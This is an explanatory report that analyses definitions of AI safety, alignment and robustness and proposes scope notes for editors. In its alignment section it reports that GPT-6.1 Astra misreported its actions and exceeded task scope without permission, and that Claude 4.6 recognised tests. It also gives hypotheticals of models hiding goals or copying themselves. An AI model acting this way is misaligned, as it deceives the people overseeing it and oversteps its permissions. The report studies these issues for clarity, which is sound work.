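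Another possible starting point is the early use of the phrase "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, write that people have defined the field by catastrophic risk for as long as the phrase has existed. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the phrase to discussions, prominent from the mid-2000s, about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. If we start there, "AI safety" originally referred to existential risk and was later extended to problems such as biased hiring software.

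| Starting point | Systemic injustice | Existential risk | Emotional wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety science | new kind of harm | new kind of harm | milder harm |
| Early use of "AI safety" | new kind of harm | original meaning | milder harm |
| Prevention of any harm from AI | already included | already included | already included |

The safety-science definition has also changed. Habli writes that the field traditionally dealt with physical damage and more recently added psychological wellbeing and the environment. By the older definition, treating pollution as a safety concern would also count as creep.

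Existential risk is an awkward case even from Fearnley and Habli's own starting point, because extinction would kill everyone and engineers have always counted death as a harm. They reply that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. This is a good answer for a future in which people survive while machines make all the decisions, but not for one in which an AI-designed virus kills everyone.

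"AI safety" therefore clearly now covers more than engineers usually mean by "safety". It is less certain that the meaning of "AI safety" has itself expanded, and for existential risk that claim is probably wrong.

The scope of "safety" can also shrink. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limit *International AI Safety Report 2026* to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous year's edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to complement other assessments, including a United Nations panel's, so they may still regard the omitted subjects as part of safety.

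### Benefits and costs of the wider meaning

Fearnley and Habli name two benefits of a wider definition. The first is broader risk management. A team that checks only a model's data and code may miss harm that comes from how people use the model, and the wider definition gives the team a reason to look for that harm. The team may also notice trade-offs, for example when a measure that prevents injury restricts users' freedom.

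The second benefit is to safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago, when everyone could assume that the harm was mainly physical. Now that "safety" might also mean fairness or emotional wellbeing, developers have to state which harms they considered, why, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli present this as an opportunity but don't show that safety cases have become clearer. A developer could also exploit the wider meaning by writing "safe" without saying which harms it tested for.

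The main problem they describe is conflict within the field. After the 2023 summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace-safety regulator to also prevent discrimination and save the jobs of laid-off workers. Other researchers object to the inclusion of existential risk, partly because they do not want to be associated with movements such as effective altruism. The shared word may not be the main cause of these disputes, because people who compete for the same grants and the same ministers' attention would probably disagree even if they used different words.

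A broad definition of safety can also obscure who is responsible for a given harm. If algorithmic discrimination counts as a safety, ethics and governance issue, each team in a company can assume that another is handling it. A broad definition can also make it easier for developers to present general improvements in capability as progress on safety, a practice called safetywashing.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress or regress. They think that a definition covering everything would be useless in practice, and that one restricted to traditional engineering would miss serious harm. They advise researchers and policymakers to state which conception they are using.

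### Choosing a definition by its purpose

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do take a side. They use a method called conceptual engineering, in which philosophers decide what a concept is for and then look for the definition that serves those purposes best. They compare three definitions of AI safety as a field:

- **The Safety Conception:** a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI.
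- **The Catastrophic Conception:** the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.
- **The Engineering Conception:** a project belongs if it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

They suspect that many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked but do not follow it in practice. A researcher may say that AI safety covers all harm from AI and then treat a paper on racial bias as belonging to another field. Philosophers call the definition people state their "manifest concept" and the one they act on their "operative concept".

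One purpose Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the definition to serve is to explain why the projects everyone recognises as AI safety belong together. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception does this badly because most technical work uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. The Engineering Conception leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, which has long been central to the field.

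The other purpose is to reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each setting its priorities by one of the definitions. The catastrophic community rules out projects on lesser harms without weighing their merits, and the engineering community does the same to projects that use methods other than engineering. The community that follows the Safety Conception can still spend most of its money on preventing catastrophes if that would prevent the most harm.

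The argument from the second purpose is close to circular. If the aim is to reduce every kind of harm from AI, a definition that includes every attempt to do so has an obvious advantage. Other definitions suit other purposes. An inspector certifying a medical device needs a list of harms to test for, which "any harm" does not provide.

The comparison also assumes that the broad community would rank projects by merit, which no definition can guarantee. A specialised community might reduce more harm because its members share methods and can judge each other's work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no data on how broad and narrow research fields have performed.

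The Safety Conception still excludes some work. Research on whether a government has the right to let software make certain decisions is about legitimacy, not harm. Research on new forms of political representation is about using AI to do good. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a similarly broad view from a literature survey. They found 2,666 papers in two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023, and added 117 by following citations from influential work. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI agents, and included the papers on existential risk.

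Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms partly determined this result. A paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords. "Robust" is common in papers about the accuracy of image classifiers, so the search would have found many of those but missed a paper on discrimination that used only the word "fair". They also acknowledge that they left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where some communities have much of their discussion about AI safety. Their survey shows that AI safety research is not only about extinction, but it can't establish what share of the field is about extinction.

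Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that recent discussion of AI safety has narrowed to existential risk, while Fearnley and Habli count its inclusion as a widening. Both can be right, because adding a subject widens what a term can cover but narrows its typical use if most people then talk about the new subject.

### Safety and security

Definitions also differ on whether safety covers deliberate harm. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

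They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs, he knows something went wrong. But the checksum does not reveal tampering by Eve, who deliberately changes the message and attaches a new checksum to match. For Bob to detect Eve's changes, Alice needs to attach a code that depends on a secret key. Accidents and attacks need different defences, which is a good reason to have two words.

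Habli makes the same distinction, and others have started to adopt it. For example, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, takes its definition of safety from Lin and colleagues.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Bengio, separates safety from security differently. As Lin and colleagues note, it counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as safety and limits security to resilience against technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The 2026 edition also treats malicious use as one of its three main categories of risk, alongside malfunctions and systemic risks. Tricking a chatbot into writing malware for a crime is therefore a safety problem in these reports, although Lin and colleagues class it as a security problem.

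Intent alone does not always separate safety from security. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for malware, without trying to trick it, and the chatbot writes it. The criminal intends harm but the developer does not, and nobody has attacked the chatbot. Lin and colleagues list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" as a safety task for chatbots and preventing deliberate misuse to produce malicious code as a security task, so this case fits both. To classify it, an editor needs to know whose intention counts and whether the person attacked the system or only used it.

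Singhal offers another distinction, in which safety depends on how much risk society will tolerate from a whole system, including its users, while security depends on a policy that the system's owner writes, often for a single component. By this test, AI companies' "safety frameworks" are mostly about security, because each company sets the danger thresholds for its own models and decides what is sufficient. Singhal grants that engineers can also secure whole systems, and that security measures can make people safer. Keeping a model away from dangerous tools, for example, may prevent harm, but it does not show that society would accept the remaining risk.

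The problem is harder in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, can mean either safety or security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a separate technical term for each, so that engineers can tell the two apart before studying how they interact. One of its examples is an automated vehicle whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. A cyberattack could invalidate that argument, but reviewers are less likely to raise this if they use the same word for safety and security.

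### The renamed institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments both took the word "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. The UK went first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. Singhal describes the change as a new focus on national security and crime. The government set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. This changed the institute's remit, since a year earlier it had listed biased outputs and discrimination among its safety concerns.

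The AI Security Institute still describes its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and its website features research on how chatbots persuade people, a subject from the earlier list. The new name brought no new legal powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill.

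The new word, "security", is ambiguous too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) observes that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from cyberattack or dealing with the effects of advanced AI on national security. The institute's new focus is closer to the second meaning, so a reader who knows only the first may misunderstand what the institute does.

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist foreign rules that it considered burdensome for American companies. The center still tests American companies' AI systems, but it now also defends those companies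 against foreign regulation.

In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By that autumn the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still works on severe misuse risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new test of the risks that models pose in chemistry.

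Journalists still call it a center for AI safety, as in the headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). According to the article, officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says the center also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The end of publication probably matters more than either name change to anyone who wants to know whether a new model is dangerous.

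### Scope notes for "AI safety"

No single scope note can cover all these uses, because some writers mean a property of a system and others mean a field of research. An editor needs several entries with qualifiers:

| Preferred term | Scope note |
|---|---|
| AI safety (system property) | Freedom of an AI system, in a stated use, from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Covers accidents and foreseeable misuse, including malicious misuse. Excludes distress short of psychological injury; use "user wellbeing". For unjust treatment of a group, use "fairness". For resistance to attacks on the system itself, use "AI security (system protection)". |
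| AI safety (research field) | Research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, of any kind or severity and by any method. |
| AI safety (catastrophic-risk research) | Research that aims to prevent AI from causing mass death or the permanent loss of human control. Narrower term of "AI safety (research field)". |
| AI security (system protection) | Resilience of an AI system to deliberate interference with its data, algorithms or operation. |
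| AI security (national security) | Effects of AI on the security of states, including its use by hostile governments and terrorists. |

The third entry passes the all-some test, so it can go under the second. The system property and the research field can only be related terms. The entries also need a history note listing the institutes' successive names. Without it, someone searching for "AI safety institute" might conclude that both governments stopped testing models in 2025.

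Under these entries, a chatbot that writes malware on request has a safety problem. If an intruder alters the chatbot's training data so that it writes malware, the chatbot has a security problem, and any resulting harm to users is also a safety problem. Another editor could reasonably put all malicious misuse under security, as long as the scope notes say so.

The six facets from the previous section show how far the rival definitions differ. When a definition describes a field, the "bearer" is the research in that field, and the "evidence" is whatever shows that a project belongs to it.

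| Definition | Facets it fixes | Facets it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety science, as Fearnley and Habli state it | bearer: a system in its context; thing protected: health, property, environment; evidence: risk assessment | source of harm; circumstances; severity |
| Safety Conception | bearer: research projects; source: development and deployment of AI; severity: any; evidence: the project's aim | thing protected; circumstances |
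| Catastrophic Conception | bearer: research projects; thing protected: mainly humanity; source: future AI systems; severity: catastrophic | circumstances; evidence |
| Engineering Conception | bearer: research projects; source: AI systems; evidence: use of safety-engineering methods | thing protected; circumstances; severity |
| Lin and colleagues | bearer: an AI system; thing protected: individuals, environments, institutions; source: unintended causes; circumstances: uncertain inputs, goals, data or deployment | severity; evidence |
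| Bengio and colleagues | bearer: general-purpose AI; source: malicious use, malfunctions, systemic effects | thing protected; circumstances; severity; evidence |

Severity is the hardest facet to define precisely. In safety science, each industry sets its own limit, and Lin and colleagues set none. The Catastrophic Conception restricts severity, but "catastrophic" has borderline cases too, and an accident that kills a hundred people may be one.

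## Alignment: with what, with whom, and shown how

Roughly, an AI system is aligned if it matches what people want from it. This leaves open which wants count (people's instructions, say, or their long-term interests), whose wants count, and whether the system's goals have to match or only its behaviour. The six facets used earlier for "safety" already include the evidence for a property, but "alignment" needs these three further facets.

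### Six possible targets

The philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six things that a system could align with in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). They can differ even in a simple request. Suppose a user tells an AI travel agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday:

| Target | What the system tries to match | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the literal words | book the cheapest ticket, with two stops and a night in an airport |
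| Expressed intentions | what the user meant | book the cheapest flight that arrives at a sensible hour |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's past choices show | book a dearer direct flight, because the user has always paid extra for one |
| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and well informed | book a Thursday flight, because the user has not heard about Friday's strike |
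| Interests | what is best for the user | book nothing, because the user has just had surgery and should not fly |
| Values | what is morally right, as the user or society sees it | pay full price, although falsely claiming a student discount would be cheaper |

Instructions are the easiest target to check, but a travel agent that follows them only literally is not very useful. Targets further down the table leave more to the system's own judgement. The system may be right that flying after surgery is risky, but the user may have accepted the risk because a parent is dying in Rome. Gabriel thought that people disagree too much about morality for designers to build in one moral theory, and that designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

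"Values" can be divided further. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, distinguish values, which are broad priorities such as equality, from norms, which are expectations for a particular setting, such as disclosing one's sources. They treat moral judgements, such as "lying is wrong", as a third category. A chatbot could share a culture's respect for the elderly and still break that culture's norms by calling an old man by his first name.

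### Whose wishes, and which part of the system

People often want different things from the same system. A member who asks a gym's chatbot to cancel a membership wants to leave, but the gym wants to keep the fee. A chatbot that talks the member into staying is aligned with the gym but not with the member. People who give the system no instructions may also have a stake, such as the neighbours of someone who asks a chatbot how to make fireworks.

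Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. A shop assistant who never steals may be honest or may have noticed the camera, and the manager cannot tell which by watching. A model may answer truthfully because it aims to inform people, or because it aims for high scores and truthful answers earned them in training. The second aim would give it a reason to lie if a lie would later score higher.

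Definitions of alignment differ on these questions. The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a conference in California, state that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should align with human values. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition in *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants.

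Under Christiano's definition, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes the operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned. A harmful mistake is therefore not necessarily misalignment, and a misaligned system could behave well for years. The definition also does not require the operator to want anything good.

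### The Singapore Consensus

A more recent definition has wide support. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a report on research priorities in AI safety, defines alignment in its glossary as "Creating/modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis "tends to be on behaviour". The report followed a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes. The second edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published after a meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries, kept the same wording.

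Both editions warn that other authors use non-equivalent definitions, and that the glossary only explains how each document uses its terms. The word "consensus" therefore overstates the agreement, since participants agreed on what to research but not necessarily on what "alignment" should mean.

The definition also describes an activity, creating or modifying AI. It suits "she works on alignment", but it fails the substitution rule in "the model's alignment got worse", where the word names a property. It does not specify whose intentions count either. That question arises in the glossary's entry for "validation", which is defined as ensuring that a system meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society".

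The remark about behaviour describes an emphasis, and some researchers do study goals or values. A practical reason for the emphasis is that behaviour is much easier to test. If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, and the tests are a random sample of its real use, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 1% of real cases. (A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 with a probability of 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%.) No similar calculation exists for goals. Song and colleagues point out that even tests of a model's values can give very different results after simple changes to the experiment.

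The calculation also fails if the model can distinguish a test from real use, because the tests are then no longer a sample of real use. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues describe this problem in tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model often wrote that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence about the model's actual alignment. Good behaviour in those tests was therefore weak evidence of good goals, though this does not show that the model had bad ones. Possible remedies include removing the cues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during it.

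### What 281 papers treat as alignment

Dönmez and Falenska examined how language technology researchers use the word "alignment". They searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research in that field, for work on "sociotechnical" alignment, meaning work on whether AI behaves in socially desirable ways. They began with 37,260 English abstracts from 2022 to 2025 and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two of seven keywords, such as "alignment", "moral" and "preferences". Removing off-topic clusters, such as medical papers, left 790. Three annotators read those titles and abstracts and found 497 papers about alignment, of which 281 dealt with text and had a sociotechnical focus.

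Software then sorted the 281 papers into ten clusters by the words in their abstracts, and Dönmez and Falenska grouped the clusters into seven framings:

| Framing | Papers | What an aligned system does |
|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation | 75 | gives answers that people rate highly |
| Value, moral and cultural compatibility | 66 | matches the values, moral judgements or norms of some population |
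| Bias and fairness | 45 | treats demographic and political groups alike |
| Safety constraints | 32 | refuses harmful requests, even from users who try to trick it |
| Personalisation | 25 | suits a particular user |
| Multilingual transfer | 21 | keeps its trained behaviour in other languages |
| Factual reliability | 17 | stays accurate and consistent through a conversation |

A paper from any row of the table could report that a method "improves alignment", and a reader who had a different row's meaning in mind would misunderstand the result. For example, a method that makes a chatbot suit its user better may also make it worse at refusing that user's harmful requests.

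The 32 papers on safety constraints make up about 11% of the sample, but this probably understates the interest in safety. The software assigned each paper to one cluster, while annotators could give it several labels, and they chose safety more often than any other named target. The sample also excludes work without a sociotechnical focus and papers published elsewhere, so the 11% does not measure safety's share of all alignment research. Within the 32 papers, "safety" ranged from general governance to bias and ethics. Many took their safety standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suited the system's intended users.

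The annotators' most common label was "underspecified", meaning that the abstract did not clearly state what the system should align with. Some of those papers may state a target in the main text. But Dönmez and Falenska also closely read all the papers on values, morals and culture, and found many loose definitions there too. Some papers used "values" for anything a researcher could measure or optimise, from demographic patterns to directions in a model's internal activity.

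Research on values still tends to measure behaviour. Many of the 28 papers in the values cluster compare a model's answers to survey-style questions with people's answers. This tests what the model says about equality, for example, but not whether it would act accordingly.

The largest group, on preference optimisation, relies on ratings in which people compare two answers. Training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Dönmez and Falenska advise researchers who measure only preferences not to write "human values" unless they can justify the stronger term. This is good advice, because preferring the shorter of two recipes doesn't show what someone thinks about a moral question such as justice.

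### Whether alignment belongs under safety

Alignment is a subset of safety only if every aligned system is safe. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that not every aligned system is safe, and that alignment should not be considered a subset of safety. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper on 7 March 2023, so its examples are older systems such as GPT-3 and LaMDA, but the argument does not depend on them.

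Khlaaf applies to alignment a distinction that engineers already make between system requirements and safety requirements. A system requirement states what a system should do to satisfy its stakeholders' needs or intent, while a safety requirement limits the harm the system may do, including harm it does while working exactly as intended. Human values are one kind of need or intent, so Khlaaf considers "value alignment" a system requirement. Developers who treat it as a safety requirement check whether the system does what they intended, but may never ask whom that could harm.

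In the paper's example, a self-driving car is required to move into the appropriate lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that the car not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to speed up, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate for three seconds slows a car from 100 to about 78 kilometres an hour. A car that always reaches the correct lane, but does so by cutting in front of other drivers and making them brake harder than this, is aligned with its specification because it meets the first requirement, but unsafe because it breaks the second.

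A system can also be safe but misaligned. Suppose a father wants a chess program to let his young daughter win, but the program plays to win every game. Its goal and behaviour both differ from what he wants, and nobody is in danger. A more serious case is a model that would copy itself to another computer if it could, but runs on a machine with no network connection, where staff check every output. The model is misaligned, but the system around it may be safe as long as those barriers hold. The Singapore Consensus calls such monitoring and intervention "control" and lists it separately from alignment.

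A defender of alignment can object that the self-driving car is not aligned. The passenger presumably also wants to avoid a crash, and other drivers do not want to be cut off. On this view, the car meets one badly chosen requirement instead of doing what people want. If "aligned" meant that a system never does anything the people it affects would reject if they understood the consequences, nearly every aligned system would be safe, and the word could be classified under "safety".

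Khlaaf anticipates part of this objection. Even if developers specify their values so as to prevent harm, they still need a risk assessment, because a system that meets well-intentioned specifications can do harm that nobody foresaw. CFCs are an example from outside AI. Manufacturers adopted these gases for refrigerators around 1930 because they were less toxic and less flammable than the alternatives, and scientists took more than forty years to realise that they could destroy the ozone layer. CFCs did what everyone wanted of a refrigerant at the time. If "aligned" means what people would accept with full information, CFCs were not aligned, but that definition could not have helped anyone testing a refrigerator in 1930, because nobody had the information.

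The best reply to Khlaaf is that alignment and safety are indeed different properties, but safety assessors still can't leave alignment out. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm. A model with goals that conflict with its users' goals fits this definition, so thorough assessors have to look for such goals. They also have to allow for a model that hides them, a problem that doesn't arise when testing ordinary products. Alignment then contributes to safety, as good brakes contribute to road safety, but it isn't a kind of safety. In a thesaurus, this would be an associative relation of cause and effect.

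This reply does not resolve Khlaaf's practical concern that developers may offer evidence of alignment when asked for evidence of safety. Khlaaf notes that people have used human involvement in a system, such as correcting its answers during training, as grounds for claiming that it is inherently aligned and for overlooking further safety measures. A regulator who knows that alignment and safety differ can ask for evidence of both.

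Alignment research is a subfield of safety research only if all of it aims to reduce harm. The survey's sample includes papers on personalisation, humour and verbosity. Some of this work may reduce harm, but much of it only makes chatbots more pleasant to use. An editor therefore has to exclude such work from "alignment" or list the two fields as related terms instead of placing one under the other.

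### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, for example, answers these questions in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls the first value the foundation and explains it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

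In new text quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, fails people in cases they did not anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is about to send an angry email and might later regret it. The model can raise the point, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In Gabriel's terms, the model should follow the user's intentions and use its guess about informed preferences only as a reason to speak up.

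OpenAI uses a ranking it calls the chain of command to decide whose intent counts. The company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Harm minimisation and care are the main protections for people who give no instructions, such as the fireworks user's neighbours. An earlier OpenAI post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue.

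OpenAI's Spec fits Khlaaf's distinction because it lists harm minimisation as a separate value from faithfulness to intent. The second value would be unnecessary if faithfulness to intent were enough to make a model safe.

The Spec mostly governs behaviour. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, describes it as a set of rules for action, unlike Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. One of the Spec's highest-ranking rules requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. That rule addresses the problem Apollo met with Claude 4.6, but only if the model already obeys it.

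The old Spec also listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk, a distinction that Christiano's definition depends on. Mowshowitz reports that the new version combines them as failures that originate with the model, and he would have kept them apart. The distinction matters because if a model deletes the wrong file by mistake, its developers need to make it more competent, but if it deletes the file to hide something, a more competent version may be more dangerous. Overall, though, Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the October revision is weak evidence that OpenAI has changed what it means by alignment.

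### The alignment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra

A month before the new Spec, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model partly because of its results on alignment tests. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October 2026 in ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. It was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) described alignment as "how well the model adheres to what humans would like it to do".

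Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. One was deception, because it did not always report truthfully to users what it had or had not done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it would continue a task without getting permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

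Zeff presents deception as the failure of alignment and scope authorisation as "another issue". Both are failures of alignment by Zeff's own explanation of the word, because users would like a model to ask before it exceeds its task. Christiano's definition leaves both cases unclear. A model might report an action it never took because it lost track of what it had done, or because it was trying to look successful. Only the second reason would show that it was not trying to do what its user wanted.

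OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Describing the decision in terms of safety is reasonable if alignment contributes to safety, because a model that acts without permission and then misreports its actions is harder to supervise. But a model that passed both tests could still be unsafe. For example, it could write malware for a criminal while asking him for permission at every step and reporting its actions truthfully.

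### Scope notes for "alignment"

An editor needs separate entries for "alignment" as behaviour, as goals and as research. Under the entries below, OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at "alignment (behaviour)", where the target was its users' wish for honest reports and a say in what it did. Showing whether its "alignment (goals)" had also changed would take other evidence, such as signs that it misreported its actions more often when it expected to gain from doing so.

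| Preferred term | Scope note |
|---|---|
| alignment (behaviour) | Match between what an AI system does and what stated people want, in stated circumstances. State the target: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Covers mismatches from any cause, including mistakes. Related term: "AI safety (system property)". |
| alignment (goals) | Match between what an AI system is trying to do and what stated people want. State the target, as above. Excludes mistakes and lack of ability. Good behaviour in tests is evidence of this property but does not establish it. Related term: "AI safety (system property)". |
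| alignment (research field) | Research on how to give AI systems either property. Includes work that does not aim to reduce harm, such as work on humour. For work that measures only ratings, do not use "value alignment". Related term: "AI safety (research field)". |

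## Robustness: of what, against what, and within what tolerance

Roughly, an AI system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. But "this model is robust" is incomplete until the speaker says which property should last, which changes it should survive, and how much loss is acceptable. Two people who call a model robust may have different answers in mind and so make different claims.

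In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) found that the word "robustness" does not appear in the indexes of three influential machine learning textbooks, although researchers use it constantly. They give four examples of systems that were not robust enough. A program for diagnosing pneumonia relied on irrelevant marks at the edges of X-rays. A program for eye disease could not grade many images from clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor. A coloured patch in the scene disabled the vision system of self-driving cars. A program that estimated loan risks became unfair after a few months because privileged applicants had learned to game it.

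### One definition with places to fill

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation. The target is whatever should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy. The modifier is whatever changes, the domain is the range of changes that matter, and the tolerance is the largest acceptable effect on the target. In symbols, the target *T* is robust if

*d*(*T*, *T*<sub>*m*</sub>) ≤ *α* for every *m* in *D*,

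where *T*<sub>*m*</sub> is the target after someone sets the modifier to *m*, *d* measures the difference, *D* is the domain and *α* is the tolerance. The modifier and the domain together specify the changes.

Suppose a tumour detector is right 94% of the time, and a hospital with three kinds of scanner will accept a difference of two percentage points. The detector is robust for this hospital if its accuracy stays between 92% and 96% on all three. Taken literally, this range also rules out an improvement to 97%, so a tester would normally count only losses. The result applies only to these three kinds of scanner.

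What should be robust, against what, and within what tolerance all depend on the system's use. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues compare a video filter for children with a shoplifting detector in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025). The filter should let through almost nothing harmful, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. The detector's owner may prefer to catch nearly every thief and put up with false alarms. "Performance" is therefore measured differently in each case. The relevant changes also depend on the use. Deliberate attacks matter a great deal to the maker of a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Freiesleben and Grote would tolerate less change in a program that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

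They reject the view that "robustness" is an umbrella term for unrelated things. If they are right, most of the confusion arises because the term is general, not ambiguous, and speakers can fix it by adding detail. A few uses still need a separate label. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) proves that a learning algorithm generalises, meaning it does about as well on new data as on its training data, if and only if it is "weakly robust". There the word describes a training procedure, not the finished model. Tamponi and colleagues also report that some computer-vision researchers use "robustness" for performance on a held-out test set, with no deliberate change in conditions.

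### Three common formulas

Researchers often use formulas that fill some of the places in advance. The strictest is local robustness. A model *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε*.

The model's output must stay exactly the same for every input within distance *ε* of the original. In an example from part 2 of ISO's 24029 series on neural networks (ISO, 2023), a photo of a car should still be labelled "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove this for a given photo, or find a rotation that changes the label, but a proof for one photo does not apply to others.

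The distance measure matters as much as *ε*. Digital images commonly store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a tester might let every pixel change by up to 8. A slight rotation can change the pixels along the car's outline by far more, so a model could pass the pixel test and fail a rotation test.

Local robustness also does not require the output to be correct. A model that labels every photo "car" is perfectly stable. Accuracy under worst-case perturbation avoids this problem:

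worst-case accuracy = share of test inputs *x*, with correct label *y*, for which *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *U*(*x*).

Here *U*(*x*) is the set of changed versions of *x* that an attacker may choose from. Theorists state their results relative to such a set, as in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), because a model can be robust to one set and not another.

Worst-case accuracy is much more demanding than accuracy under random noise. If a model misclassifies one in 10,000 allowed versions of a photo, a tester who tries 100 random versions will find no error about 99% of the time. An attacker who searches for an error may find one quickly, and worst-case accuracy counts the photo as a failure.

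The third formula concerns distribution shift, in which the data as a whole differ from the training data, for example because a hospital starts to treat older patients. If *P* is the usual data and *Q* the new data, the model is robust when

accuracy on *P* − accuracy on *Q* ≤ *α*.

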